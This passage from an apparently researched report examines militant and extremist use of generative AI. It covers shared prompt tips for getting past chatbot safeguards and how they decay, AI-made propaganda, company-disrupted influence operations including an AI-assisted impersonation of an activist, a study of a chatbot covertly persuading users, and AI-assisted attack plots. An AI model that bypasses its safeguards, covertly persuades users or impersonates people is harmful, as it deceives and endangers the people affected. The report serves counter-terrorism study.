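If a fifth of a group's working tips fail each month and members add ten new ones, the number that work settles at 50, where losses equal additions. These figures are invented, but they show why an archive is not enough. A group has to keep learning to maintain its skill, which fades within months once new contributions stop. Boko Haram's arrangement suits this kind of knowledge well. Juelich's interviewees described everyday help from outside as well as the visits, so somebody could tell them when a method had stopped working and suggest another.

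A busy forum can also supply new tips, perhaps faster than one trainer could, but it is less reliable at correcting mistakes. A trainer can watch a student go wrong, whereas forum members see only what others choose to post, which favours successes and boasts. Someone whose method led to an arrest is unlikely to return and explain what went wrong.

There is little direct evidence on how long any of this lasts. The published studies record leaderless networks sharing prompts at a single point in time, and none of the evidence described here follows the same tips or people over a year. Researchers could do this fairly easily by saving advice from open channels, retesting it at intervals under controlled conditions and recording whether members notice when it fails. Juelich's interviews cannot fill the gap for armed groups, because her witnesses left too early to say what happened when the models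 changed.

This decay matters less in two situations. First, a downloaded copy of an open-weight model stays the same, so a method that works on it keeps working, and a network that moved to such models could store its tips as it stores manuals. Second, ordinary requests need no tricks. Boko Haram's members asked chatbots some general questions with innocent uses, such as how to repair a vehicle, and anyone who has learned to ask such questions keeps the skill whatever the companies change.

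## Does AI-made propaganda reach and move people?

Online supporters of militant groups used generative AI for propaganda before they used it for much else, and they did so in places researchers could observe. AI has made propaganda much easier to produce but has done far less to help small actors reach an audience. AI is persuasive in experiments that pay people to talk to it, but an eight-week field experiment in conditions closer to daily life found almost no effect.

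### The news bulletins of 2024

In March 2024 Islamic State gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow. Four days later a 92-second video began to circulate on a private platform used by the group's followers. In it, an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and fatigues described the attack as part of "the normal context of the raging war" between Islamic State and its enemies. The Washington Post (2024) reported that supporters had made the video for a programme called News Harvest, which then released new bulletins almost every week. According to an article for GNET, the makers built such videos around official Islamic State texts, including those of its news agency, Amaq. Followers were therefore getting material they could already read, in a new format.

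A separate series of AI-presented news bulletins began after an attack in the Afghan province of Bamiyan on 17 May 2024, which killed four people, three of them Spanish tourists. The newsreader spoke Pashto and, according to VOA, resembled local residents. Another bulletin followed a bombing in Kandahar a few days later. ICSVE, an American centre that studies violent extremism, counted more than nine of these broadcasts in May and June, all under the brand "Khurasan TV". Viewers asked for versions in Urdu and Persian.

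Wells and VOA attributed the bulletins to Islamic State's Khorasan branch, but more detailed accounts point to individuals. ICSVE describes the maker of Khurasan TV as a supporter of the branch. Federico Borgonovo, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, traced an AI video to a supporter active in Islamic State's online networks, according to RNZ (2024). Borgonovo called the video an "exception to the rules" for its high production quality, but thought it average as propaganda. The branch may have wanted the skill for itself, since another GNET article says that in 2023 the branch looked into online AI courses for its propagandists.

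Religious objections led some supporters to blur their newsreaders' faces, but these objections do not explain why the format failed to become routine. The Centre for Information Resilience's *ISKP* describes one such supporter, known as Hisad, who made AI newscasts from Islamic State's weekly newspaper. According to Afghan Witness, the centre's monitoring project for Afghanistan, critics said the blurring was not enough and urged Hisad to read the news aloud over a picture of the group's flag instead, but Hisad carried on. ICSVE found no such criticism of Khurasan TV, which showed its presenter's face unblurred.

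A likelier explanation, though no researcher has established it, is that the programmes depended on one or two volunteers and gave their audience little that was new. Nobody has the job of replacing a volunteer who loses interest or goes to prison. The first viewers were also on private or encrypted channels, and most presumably supported Islamic State already. Wells notes that militants still relied mainly on ordinary audio, video and image tools in 2025, more than a year later.

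### Translations and images

AI translation is probably more useful to these groups than AI newsreaders, because it can open material to people who could not otherwise read it. Supporters have used AI to translate and repackage Islamic State's newspaper. In *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, Kozlowskyj (2025) describes a supporter who claimed to have used speech recognition software to translate an Arabic message about the Moscow attack. Kozlowskyj dates this to August 2023, seven months before the attack, so at least one detail is wrong. Kozlowskyj also says that Islamic State has begun using AI to identify potential recruits, but gives no example. Translation tools help some groups less than others, since al-Shabaab was publishing in four languages without AI.

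The European far right has used AI images more than jihadists have. Wells found such images supporting anti-immigration campaigns in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. In Britain, VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, counted AI-made posts on X by a handful of far-right groups and personalities up to 9 May 2025. The nationalist party Britain First had posted 27, the activist Tommy Robinson 16 and an account called Active Patriot 7, about 2% of those three accounts' posts. Another activist, Steve Laws, had at most 4 among 934 posts, and the account Truth Hurts had none among 182. Of 62 AI images that VOX-Pol examined, 25 were hostile to migrants, 16 to the establishment and 9 to Muslims.

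The researchers did not observe every account for the whole period from January to May. Robinson's count, for example, starts on 22 March. But even if the counts were off by half, AI material would still be a small part of what these accounts published. The accounts have plenty of other material to share, including real news clips and photographs that support the same message.

ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, was more alarmed, concluding that far-right users had "accelerated the spread of harmful content" by exploiting AI tools. This is compatible with VOX-Pol's 2% figure, which counts posts rather than views, because a few images can reach many people. The far right may also be the heaviest political user of AI content. In *Grok Chose Reform*, endhitz writes that a study of more than 65,000 posts from the 2025 German and Dutch elections found that AI content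 was marginal in volume, but that over 55% of it came from far-right actors. The summary adds that such images affected people emotionally even when they knew that AI had made them.

Some of this propaganda comes from people outside the movement. Endhitz also cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's account of a Facebook page with 192,000 followers that published Islamophobic deepfakes of British politicians. Its operator was a devout Muslim who earned about $1,500 a month from Meta's payments to creators. A movement hardly needs its own production team if strangers will make its propaganda for money.

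### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Most evidence on distribution comes from AI companies, which see an influence operation being prepared on their service and then look for its output elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both compare operations using the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content travels between platforms and communities. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, and Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* describes it.

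A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation spreads through one community on several platforms or through several communities on one platform. A Category Three operation reaches several communities on several platforms. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its content, and Category Five when celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. Category Six covers operations that cause a policy response or other concrete action, or that include a call for violence.

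The table below gives the ratings from Anthropic's September 2026 report and three OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

| Category | Operation | Who ran it, as far as the company could tell |
|---|---|---|
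| One | Fake grassroots posts praising Kenya's energy minister | One local operator, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition |
| One | Two campaigns about American data centres, tariffs and technology | Users in China, one group probably at a private firm working for provincial governments |
| Two | About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown clients |
| Two | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news outlet aimed at Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company |
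| Two | Impersonation and covert posts aimed at Iranians | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement |
| Three, lower end | A fake think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" | Users very likely in Russia |
| Three | Invented news for villagers in Bangladesh | One person, with no proof of direction by a party |
| Three | Posts and plans for Iran's "soft war" | Three Iranian state propaganda bodies |
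| Three | About 300 accounts attacking the Muslim Brotherhood | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates |
| Three, top end | Posts supplied to accounts on X and Telegram | Users linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network |
| Four, low end | Articles defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Users in several countries, including a hired operator in Pakistan |
| Four, low end | Pro-Russian articles on African news sites | One account, probably in Russia |
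| Four | Daily items on a radio station in the Central African Republic | A media coordinator for the Wagner Group's influence branch |

None of the 14 operations reached Category Five or Six. States or their contractors ran, or probably ran, about half of them, and commercial firms ran others. Only three look like the work of non-state actors with a cause of their own: the Iranian exiles' operation, the Bangladeshi one, and the one run by the cult leader's defenders, who had hired help. The companies publish the cases they consider notable, so the list does not show how common each kind of operator is.

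### Seventy websites and one radio station

LKM's operation shows that high output does not guarantee an audience. From mid-2025 the agency ran about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists. It used Anthropic's Claude to write articles and to rewrite real news with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on the posts. The articles had no single ideology, which fits a firm that writes for whoever pays, although 318 of them were about the Democratic Republic of Congo and mostly favored its government. Few real people engaged with any of it, and Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

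In the Central African Republic, AI sped up the writing of propaganda for a radio station that already had an audience. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare items with pro-Russian and anti-French messages for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group had created and funded in 2017. The operator also got material onto the national broadcaster by offering its journalists places on a Russian training programme in return for airtime. Local news outlets and Telegram channels repeated the content. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, Wagner's influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled since late 2023.

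The Rybar case allows a neater comparison. A user generated seven English-language posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Since the same model wrote all six posts in one batch, OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write them. Followers don't explain the whole gap, since the bigger account had about 700 times as many followers but over 2,600 times as many views. The posts may also have differed in appeal, though no plausible difference in wording accounts for a gap of that size.

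The ratings are based on where content appeared, not on how many people believed it, so they can make an operation look more successful than it was. The defenders of the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev reached Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina published some of their articles. Their Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, and most of their comments appeared under articles they had generated themselves. In Bangladesh, the operator reached Category Three because the videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone beyond those channels saw them.

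The Breakout Scale is a poor fit for militants in particular. Taken literally, its definition of Category Six, the highest rating, would include an Islamic State bulletin that calls for attacks even if only a dozen sympathizers saw it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but is limited for those that do not. A recruiter may need only one person to respond, and a harassment campaign may have only one target.

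### An opposition movement in exile

The closest case to the actors in this report is the operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. The MEK opposes both the Islamic Republic and the monarchists who want to restore the Pahlavi family. At least four of the people involved worked for the council's official media.

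The operators shared an AI agent whose memory files held standing instructions and the movement's founding doctrine, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session. Some of that material was ordinary covert propaganda. The operators created AI-generated presenters who looked like average Iranians, gave them Persian voices and hid that they were artificial. They ran groups of Instagram accounts whose early posts avoided mentioning the movement, so its messages would pass for neutral news. They also replaced the slogan of Iran's 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the movement's own "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", and circulated a fabricated video attacking a member of the Pahlavi family.

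More unusually, the operators cloned the Telegram account of a real activist and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn how he wrote. They then used the model to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted copy. The fake account sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people at once. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages from the conversations to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. It gathered information on other people's age, job, politics and arrest history from over 500 social media channels.

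Impersonation gives an operation access to someone else's audience. The activist had spent years earning his contacts' trust, which a stranger would not have had, even with a better-written argument. Conversations with 30 people are few beside LKM's thousands of articles, but the 30 were real people, and some could face arrest if the operation exposed them. The Breakout Scale counts platforms, so it doesn't measure that trust or risk. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two because the movement's own media and amplifier accounts distributed its content, but it could not confirm how many real people responded to the amplifier accounts. Its account also doesn't establish whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

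The MEK's operation also had resources that a leaderless network lacks: staff, managers, a committee that approved content, and outlets on television, satellite and shortwave radio. Anthropic thought the operation was probably centrally directed but couldn't verify this, because the participants used separate accounts and didn't visibly coordinate.

The Bangladeshi operator is a better guide to what one person can do. Working from Gaibandha District, the operator supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, by generating false stories in Bengali for rural supporters with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which software turned into audio and video with little supervision. Writing and recording that much by hand would have taken a small team, which makes this the clearest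 example of AI removing a limit on production. There is no evidence that the videos found many viewers.

### What the experiments found

AI looks much more persuasive in experiments. In a typical one, people state how far they agree with a political position, talk to a chatbot instructed to change their mind, and then answer again. A control group has a neutral conversation, and the difference between the groups is the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared a conversation with a single written message from the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive for one model and 52% more for another, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale compared with 7 for reading. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to the first model remained.

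Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared the topics in advance. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers. Much of AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did equally well.

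*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on real petitions and donations with 14,779 British adults. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased action mainly among those who already did.

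That last result matters most for extremists because they recruit among people who already share some of their grievances. It suggests that an AI conversation might push sympathizers to do something they had been putting off. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, and the researchers caution that their results may not extend to behaviour that takes more effort or risk. None of these experiments tested extremist material or any act that could lead to prison.

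Bocconi University reports that small AI models already match people at persuading with a single message. Militants could therefore write posts and articles with a freely downloaded model instead of the best one, although conversations have larger effects.

### Why the effects shrink outside the experiment

People in these experiments are paid to pay attention, while someone scrolling through a phone can ignore a post, stop reading it or never see it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a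 natural opening. Others used a normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

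The covert version lost most of its effect in two places. Many people never heard the argument, because few conversations gave the chatbot a reason to bring it up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of that group never met the subject. Being assigned the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068. Multiplying the two gives the overall result, apart from rounding:

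0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

Even when the argument got through, it had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A chatbot that mentions a policy in passing while helping with a household budget has much less room to persuade than one whose whole task is to discuss that policy. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their minds no more than the rest. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

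Velez and colleagues tested how an AI company might influence its own users, and an extremist group is in a weaker position. The study's participants had already chosen to open the chatbot and were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. A militant must first attract strangers, on platforms that may delete the account, and readers who recognize the source may reject it at once. But the covert chatbot was deliberately restrained, and it addressed ordinary voters rather than people looking for a cause. Someone who joins an extremist channel and starts a long conversation with its chatbot is more like a participant in the open version of the experiment. The evidence therefore counts strongly against mass persuasion by small groups, but much less against their recruiting a few people who are already interested.

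### Making it or getting it seen

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* gives a general reason why reach usually decides the outcome. A popular item often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical one, but the best message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. Suppose a post wins over 1 in every 1,000 viewers, and AI doubles that rate. On the X account with 150,000 views, the number of converts would rise from 150 to 300. On the account with 57 views, it would rise from about one for every eighteen such posts to about one for every nine.

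For small actors trying to influence the public, the main barrier is therefore getting seen. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) forecasts that AI will help actors with few resources mainly by making production easier, while most people will go on consuming little political news. Campaign budgets also suggest that reach is the main barrier. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. The plans included local agents and large public events, which a language model cannot supply.

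Production still matters when an audience wants something that nobody makes. The viewers who asked Khurasan TV for Urdu and Persian bulletins had already found the channel, and a volunteer could use AI to make the bulletins without knowing either language. A group with an audience like this gains more from the same AI software than a group with no followers.

Software agents that run accounts could weaken the barrier. Wells reports a warning from Tech Against Terrorism that they might let bots spread terrorist material on a large scale. Having many accounts has achieved little on its own so far. The Malaysian operation had about a thousand fake X accounts and showed no sign of reaching real communities, and LKM's 250 commenters mostly gave the appearance of a readership. Agents that hold conversations are more worrying, because AI persuades best in conversation and one operator could talk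 to hundreds of people at a time. The agents would still have to find people to talk to. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used a flirtatious chatbot and may have defrauded hundreds of men a month. The scammers found their targets through paid social media advertisements, which OpenAI considers a key part of the scam. A banned organization would find it harder to buy such advertisements openly, so its agents would depend on stolen identities, existing channels or whoever happened to reply.

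A crisis can quickly supply an audience. After a knife attack killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, one X account that used AI images to promote the conspiracy theory of a "great replacement" of white Europeans gained millions of impressions, according to a third GNET article. The account had a verified badge, which gives posts extra prominence. Amnesty International (2025) calculated that Tommy Robinson's posts had over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack, and criticized X for boosting paying accounts and posts that provoke heated replies. Amnesty's figure covers all of Robinson's posts, not just AI-made ones, and one person can account for several views. AI lets accounts respond to a crisis faster, publishing striking images before reporters have established the facts. But the accounts that benefited already had followers or a badge, and an unknown sympathizer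 posting the same image would probably have gone unnoticed.

The third way past the barrier is a broadcaster or publisher that will carry the material, knowingly or not. The pro-Russian articles in Africa appeared on news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, yet his byline was on 53 articles online. The operation's own Facebook pages, which posed as African news outlets, did far worse. One had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. Being able to produce articles easily can help an operation get onto real news sites, because an understaffed local newsroom may accept a fluent, free article in the right language. Far-right activists and hacktivists could try this more easily than jihadists, whose material few editors would print by mistake. Jihadists can still get coverage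 when their methods are new. News Harvest began on a private platform, and far more people probably learned of it from the Washington Post's report than ever watched a bulletin there.

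## Does AI help individuals and small cells carry out attacks?

People who have already decided to attack may turn to a chatbot for help. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots involving people who did so. ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, published it on 28 October 2026. The researchers identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, so the twelfth presumably came earlier. They excluded the many sympathizers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda, because they were studying AI's role in operations. They judge that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities".

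Twelve plots are few compared with the total number of attacks. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the European police agency's annual terrorism report, counts 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, most of them by lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. Even if all eleven recent plots had taken place in the EU that year, and Europol had counted every one, they would make up only about a quarter of the total. The plots were actually spread over two continents and nearly two years. However, the true number of plots involving AI may be higher, since security agencies often do not disclose how a suspect used it.

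The dataset is useful for learning what attackers ask chatbots for. It also cannot show what the chatbots added, because it contains no plots without AI for comparison. Europe's overall record offers a rough baseline. According to *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026), about half of the 45 attacks failed or were foiled, and the attacks killed six people. A much higher success rate among AI-assisted plots would suggest that chatbots helped, but the comparison would be crude. For example, a chatbot company may notice a plotter's questions, which would make AI-assisted plots easier to stop.

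Other lists are longer because they have a broader scope. Adam Hadley's count of more than 30 plots and attacks for Tech Against Terrorism includes cases from outside Europe and North America. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, sort the uses in their own database into learning, visualizing the attack, and refining tactics in conversation. These uses could differ greatly in importance. A picture of the planned attack may strengthen someone's resolve but doesn't make them more competent. Learning from a chatbot mostly replaces learning from a search engine or a forum. Refining tactics in conversation is most likely to help because it is the closest to coaching.

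### Judging a single case

Uplift is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with AI and without it. Investigators can't measure it from a single attack because they can't rerun the attack without the chatbot. They can still judge how hard the task was for that person, what the person already knew, and what help was available elsewhere.

AI was a convenience if the attacker would have done about the same thing at about the same time without it. It sped up preparation if the attack would otherwise have come later. It changed the outcome if the attack would otherwise have failed, done less harm or never happened.

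Speed can itself raise the chance of success, because each week of planning gives the police another opportunity to intervene. Suppose a plotter runs a 3% risk of arrest every week. A plan that takes 20 weeks then escapes detection about 54% of the time, and one that takes 10 weeks about 74% of the time:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

But if the chatbot's records double the weekly risk to 6%, the 10-week plan also gets through only about 54% of the time (0.94¹⁰), so finishing sooner doesn't improve the plotter's odds.

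### Las Vegas and New Orleans, January 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Its driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old member of the US Army's special forces, shot himself just before the blast. Seven other people suffered minor injuries, according to *Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump Hotel in Las Vegas*, a bulletin from MCAC, a Maryland security centre.

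Police found that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, what he could legally buy, and how to get a phone without identifying himself. Las Vegas sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer". OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet and warned him against harmful or illegal activity, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*.

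The two statements are compatible because McMahill was describing a new way of preparing an attack and OpenAI was describing how little the answers added. ChatGPT was probably a convenience for Livelsberger. Fortune (2025) reports that he had deployed twice to Afghanistan, and he probably knew more about weapons than almost any civilian. Officials were also unsure what set off the explosion and thought it might have been the flash from his own gun. If so, the device may not have worked as he intended, with or without advice.

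It is doubtful that this was terrorism. The authorities first investigated it as a possible terrorist act, and Livelsberger left notes with a loosely political message, calling the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country's troubles. But the FBI's special agent in charge called it "a tragic case of suicide" by a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI.

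Hours earlier, an attacker inspired by Islamic State had killed 14 people in New Orleans. There is little doubt that this was terrorism, but AI played a small part. Broekaert and Clarke report that the attacker used smart glasses for reconnaissance. Anyone with a phone can film a street, so the glasses probably only made him less conspicuous. The attack still came up in the political debate about AI. Swindle reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson cited it when the US House of Representatives passed a bill in November 2025 requiring assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI. However, he blamed propaganda for the attack, not an AI tool.

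### Pirkkala, May 2025

The Finnish school stabbing has the fullest public record of any of these cases because it went to court. On 20 May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala. All three survived. Before the attack, he had sent a newspaper a manifesto, which he allegedly wrote with ChatGPT's help (Solea, 2025, *Prompted to Harm*). Police told the court that he had used AI for hundreds of searches. The subjects included stabbing and anatomy, mass killings, police procedures, hiding evidence and writing manifestos (Yle, *School stabber convicted of three counts of attempted murder*).

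Some of the hundreds of "searches using AI" may have been ordinary searches on a service with AI built in, rather than conversations with a chatbot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1489* (2026) lists "AI search technology" beside ChatGPT among the systems that may have been involved. Teenagers in 2015 might have typed many of the same questions into a search engine. The number of searches is therefore better evidence of how much he prepared than of what the AI contributed.

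Knife attacks also require little specialist knowledge. The court found that the boy wanted to kill his victims and become famous. Despite all he had read, he failed to kill anyone, and police arrested him 12 minutes after the alarm. Help with hiding evidence was no use to him, since he allegedly filmed the attack and asked people online to save the video until his release. AI doesn't seem to have sped up the attack either, since a Finnish broadcaster reported that he had planned it for a long time. AI may have helped him most with the manifesto, which served his wish for fame. But other young attackers have written their own, so this help too looks like a convenience.

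Researchers disagree about his motive. An EU document on nihilistic violence, meaning violence for its own sake or for status online, gives no political motive for the attack. Cook reports that the boy said in the manifesto that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". Baumgartner (2025), in *AI at the Centre*, argues that he deliberately targeted girls and that his motive was plainly misogynist. Solea sees a resemblance to American school shootings and earlier violence against women. If hatred of women drove him, the attack could count as terrorism, because misogyny can be a political cause. The court's finding about fame fits nihilistic violence better. The court convicted him of three attempted murders, but a psychiatric evaluation had found him not criminally responsible, and he went into involuntary treatment instead of receiving a sentence.

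The AI Incident Database lists a similar case from Switzerland. In October 2024 a knife attacker in Zürich seriously injured three five-year-old boys, and had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Knife attacks require little technical knowledge, so this case suggests that attackers, like other people, now consult AI about whatever they are doing, and not mainly for expertise.

### Delhi, November 2025

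The explosion at Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 is the best candidate for a case in which AI's help changed the outcome. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. People died in the explosion, and if Tech Against Terrorism is right about who carried it out, it was terrorism by almost any definition.

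Building a bomb is much harder than using a knife, and a small cell without a competent bombmaker could well fail at it. Good advice could therefore matter more in Delhi than in Pirkkala. But the finding is only that the cell did research with ChatGPT and that an explosion followed. Attributing the explosion to that research would also require knowing what ChatGPT answered, whether the cell followed it, and whether any member had other instructions or training. A cell with links to an established jihadist movement is more likely to have had other instructions and training than a teenager acting alone.

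AI models refused about 80% of explosives requests in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, which also makes it less likely, though far from impossible, that the cell got a detailed answer. The cell could have received anything from general background to real help. Until investigators publish the conversations or prosecutors present them in court, the case is a reason for concern about uplift but not evidence that it occurred.

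### Sabotage, and a plot that police stopped

There is little public evidence of AI-assisted physical sabotage. In the clearest attack on infrastructure, in June 2025, a man threw an improvised explosive device onto subway tracks in New York. Wells reports that the man claimed after his arrest to have "used AI" to help make it. The claim could be true, but he may have exaggerated or blamed AI for something he learned elsewhere. It also leaves unclear which system he used, what he asked, and whether the answers improved the device. Wells lists three incidents, including this one, and at least two of them may not count as terrorism.

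Rail tracks are easy to reach, so the hard part of sabotaging them is usually making something that does serious damage and getting away afterwards. A chatbot's advice could in principle help with both. Power stations also have fences, guards and specialized equipment. A chatbot can explain public facts about them, but the saboteur still has to get in.

The man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles had used ChatGPT to create images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a dropped cigarette, according to DW. Neither request would help anyone start a fire. The images could be evidence of a preoccupation, and the legal question might be evidence of a guilty conscience or an attempt to prepare an excuse. Chat logs like these may help a prosecutor show what a suspect was thinking, but they can also put a case on a list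 of crimes involving AI even when the AI contributed nothing to the act.

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack motivated by extremist ideology. The police, quoted by ICCT, said the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of ...". Both the motive and the use of AI are allegations, and the police kept most of the details secret. Police can stop well-prepared plots as well as poor ones, so the arrest does not show that the AI's help was useless. A trial may reveal how far the preparations had gone and whether the suspect's conversations with AI had advanced them.

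### How the cases sort

The table gives the best reading of each case on the present evidence, and the kind of evidence that would change it.

| Case | Terrorism? | What AI added | Evidence that would change this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Doubtful | Convenience | Logs in which ChatGPT solved a problem that had stopped him |
| New Orleans | Yes | Convenience, from a camera more than from generative AI | Proof that he planned with the glasses' AI features |
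| Pirkkala | Disputed | Convenience | Signs that a chatbot kept him going when he might have given up |
| Delhi | Yes, on Tech Against Terrorism's account | Possibly a changed outcome, but the record is too thin | ChatGPT's answers, and the cell's earlier training |
| New York subway | Unclear | Too little evidence to tell | Logs that match the device he built |
| Montreal | Alleged | Too little evidence to tell | Plans before and after he or she consulted AI |

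No case clearly shows that AI sped up an attacker's preparation, although analysts mention this benefit most often. Hadley told DW that people who lacked time, resources or ability could now "get much further, much faster". The lack of clear cases may reflect what the police publish. A list of the questions a suspect asked an AI shows what interested the suspect, but to measure the time saved, researchers would also need to know how long the same plan would have taken with a search engine.

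The best-documented cases look the least alarming, while the most worrying one, Delhi, is among the least documented. Dramatic claims about AI may weaken once the details come out, as they did in Las Vegas. But the pattern could equally result from how evidence becomes public. A lone attacker who dies or confesses leaves a fairly simple case, whereas investigators pursuing a bomb-making cell have good reasons to keep its methods secret, including the risk of teaching others. Sceptics therefore have reason to be careful about treating the known cases as typical.

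Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore who studies terrorism, expects many more attacks that involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful. For now the cases fit that forecast better than Hadley's. European security services also describe a threat that is persistent but not fundamentally transformed, according to *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries. Most of those reports came out in 2025, however, so they could not have covered much of the growth in AI-assisted plots that ICCT and others describe.

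### Do chatbots radicalize their users?

AI could also increase the number of attackers, even if it made none of them more competent. Some analysts fear that militants will build chatbots to recruit people. In 2024 ICCT suggested that AI might automate conversations with potential recruits on social media. According to an article for GNET, Jonathan Hall, the UK's terrorism reviewer, sees the popularity of sexual chatbots as a warning and wrote that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". A group would have to run such a bot and get people to use it, so it would still face the problem of reaching an audience.

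A second possibility is that an ordinary chatbot, with no extremist group involved, may encourage a user's existing anger by agreeing with it. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, thinks AI can shorten the path to violence because it "validates grievances". *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* makes a similar argument about AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. It draws on research by the criminologist Mark Hamm and the sociologist Ramón Spaaij, who found that lone attackers usually start with a personal grievance, and that an ideology later gives it a meaning and a target. The article argues that companions constantly and unconditionally address the vulnerabilities behind this process.

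An AI companion could draw a lonely person toward extremism or away from it. It might reinforce their belief in an imagined enemy, or it might provide conversation that makes an extremist forum less attractive. The effect depends on how the companion responds when the person brings up their grievance.

#### The man at Windsor Castle

People most often cite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with Sarai, a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend. A British court convicted him of treason, not a terrorism offence.

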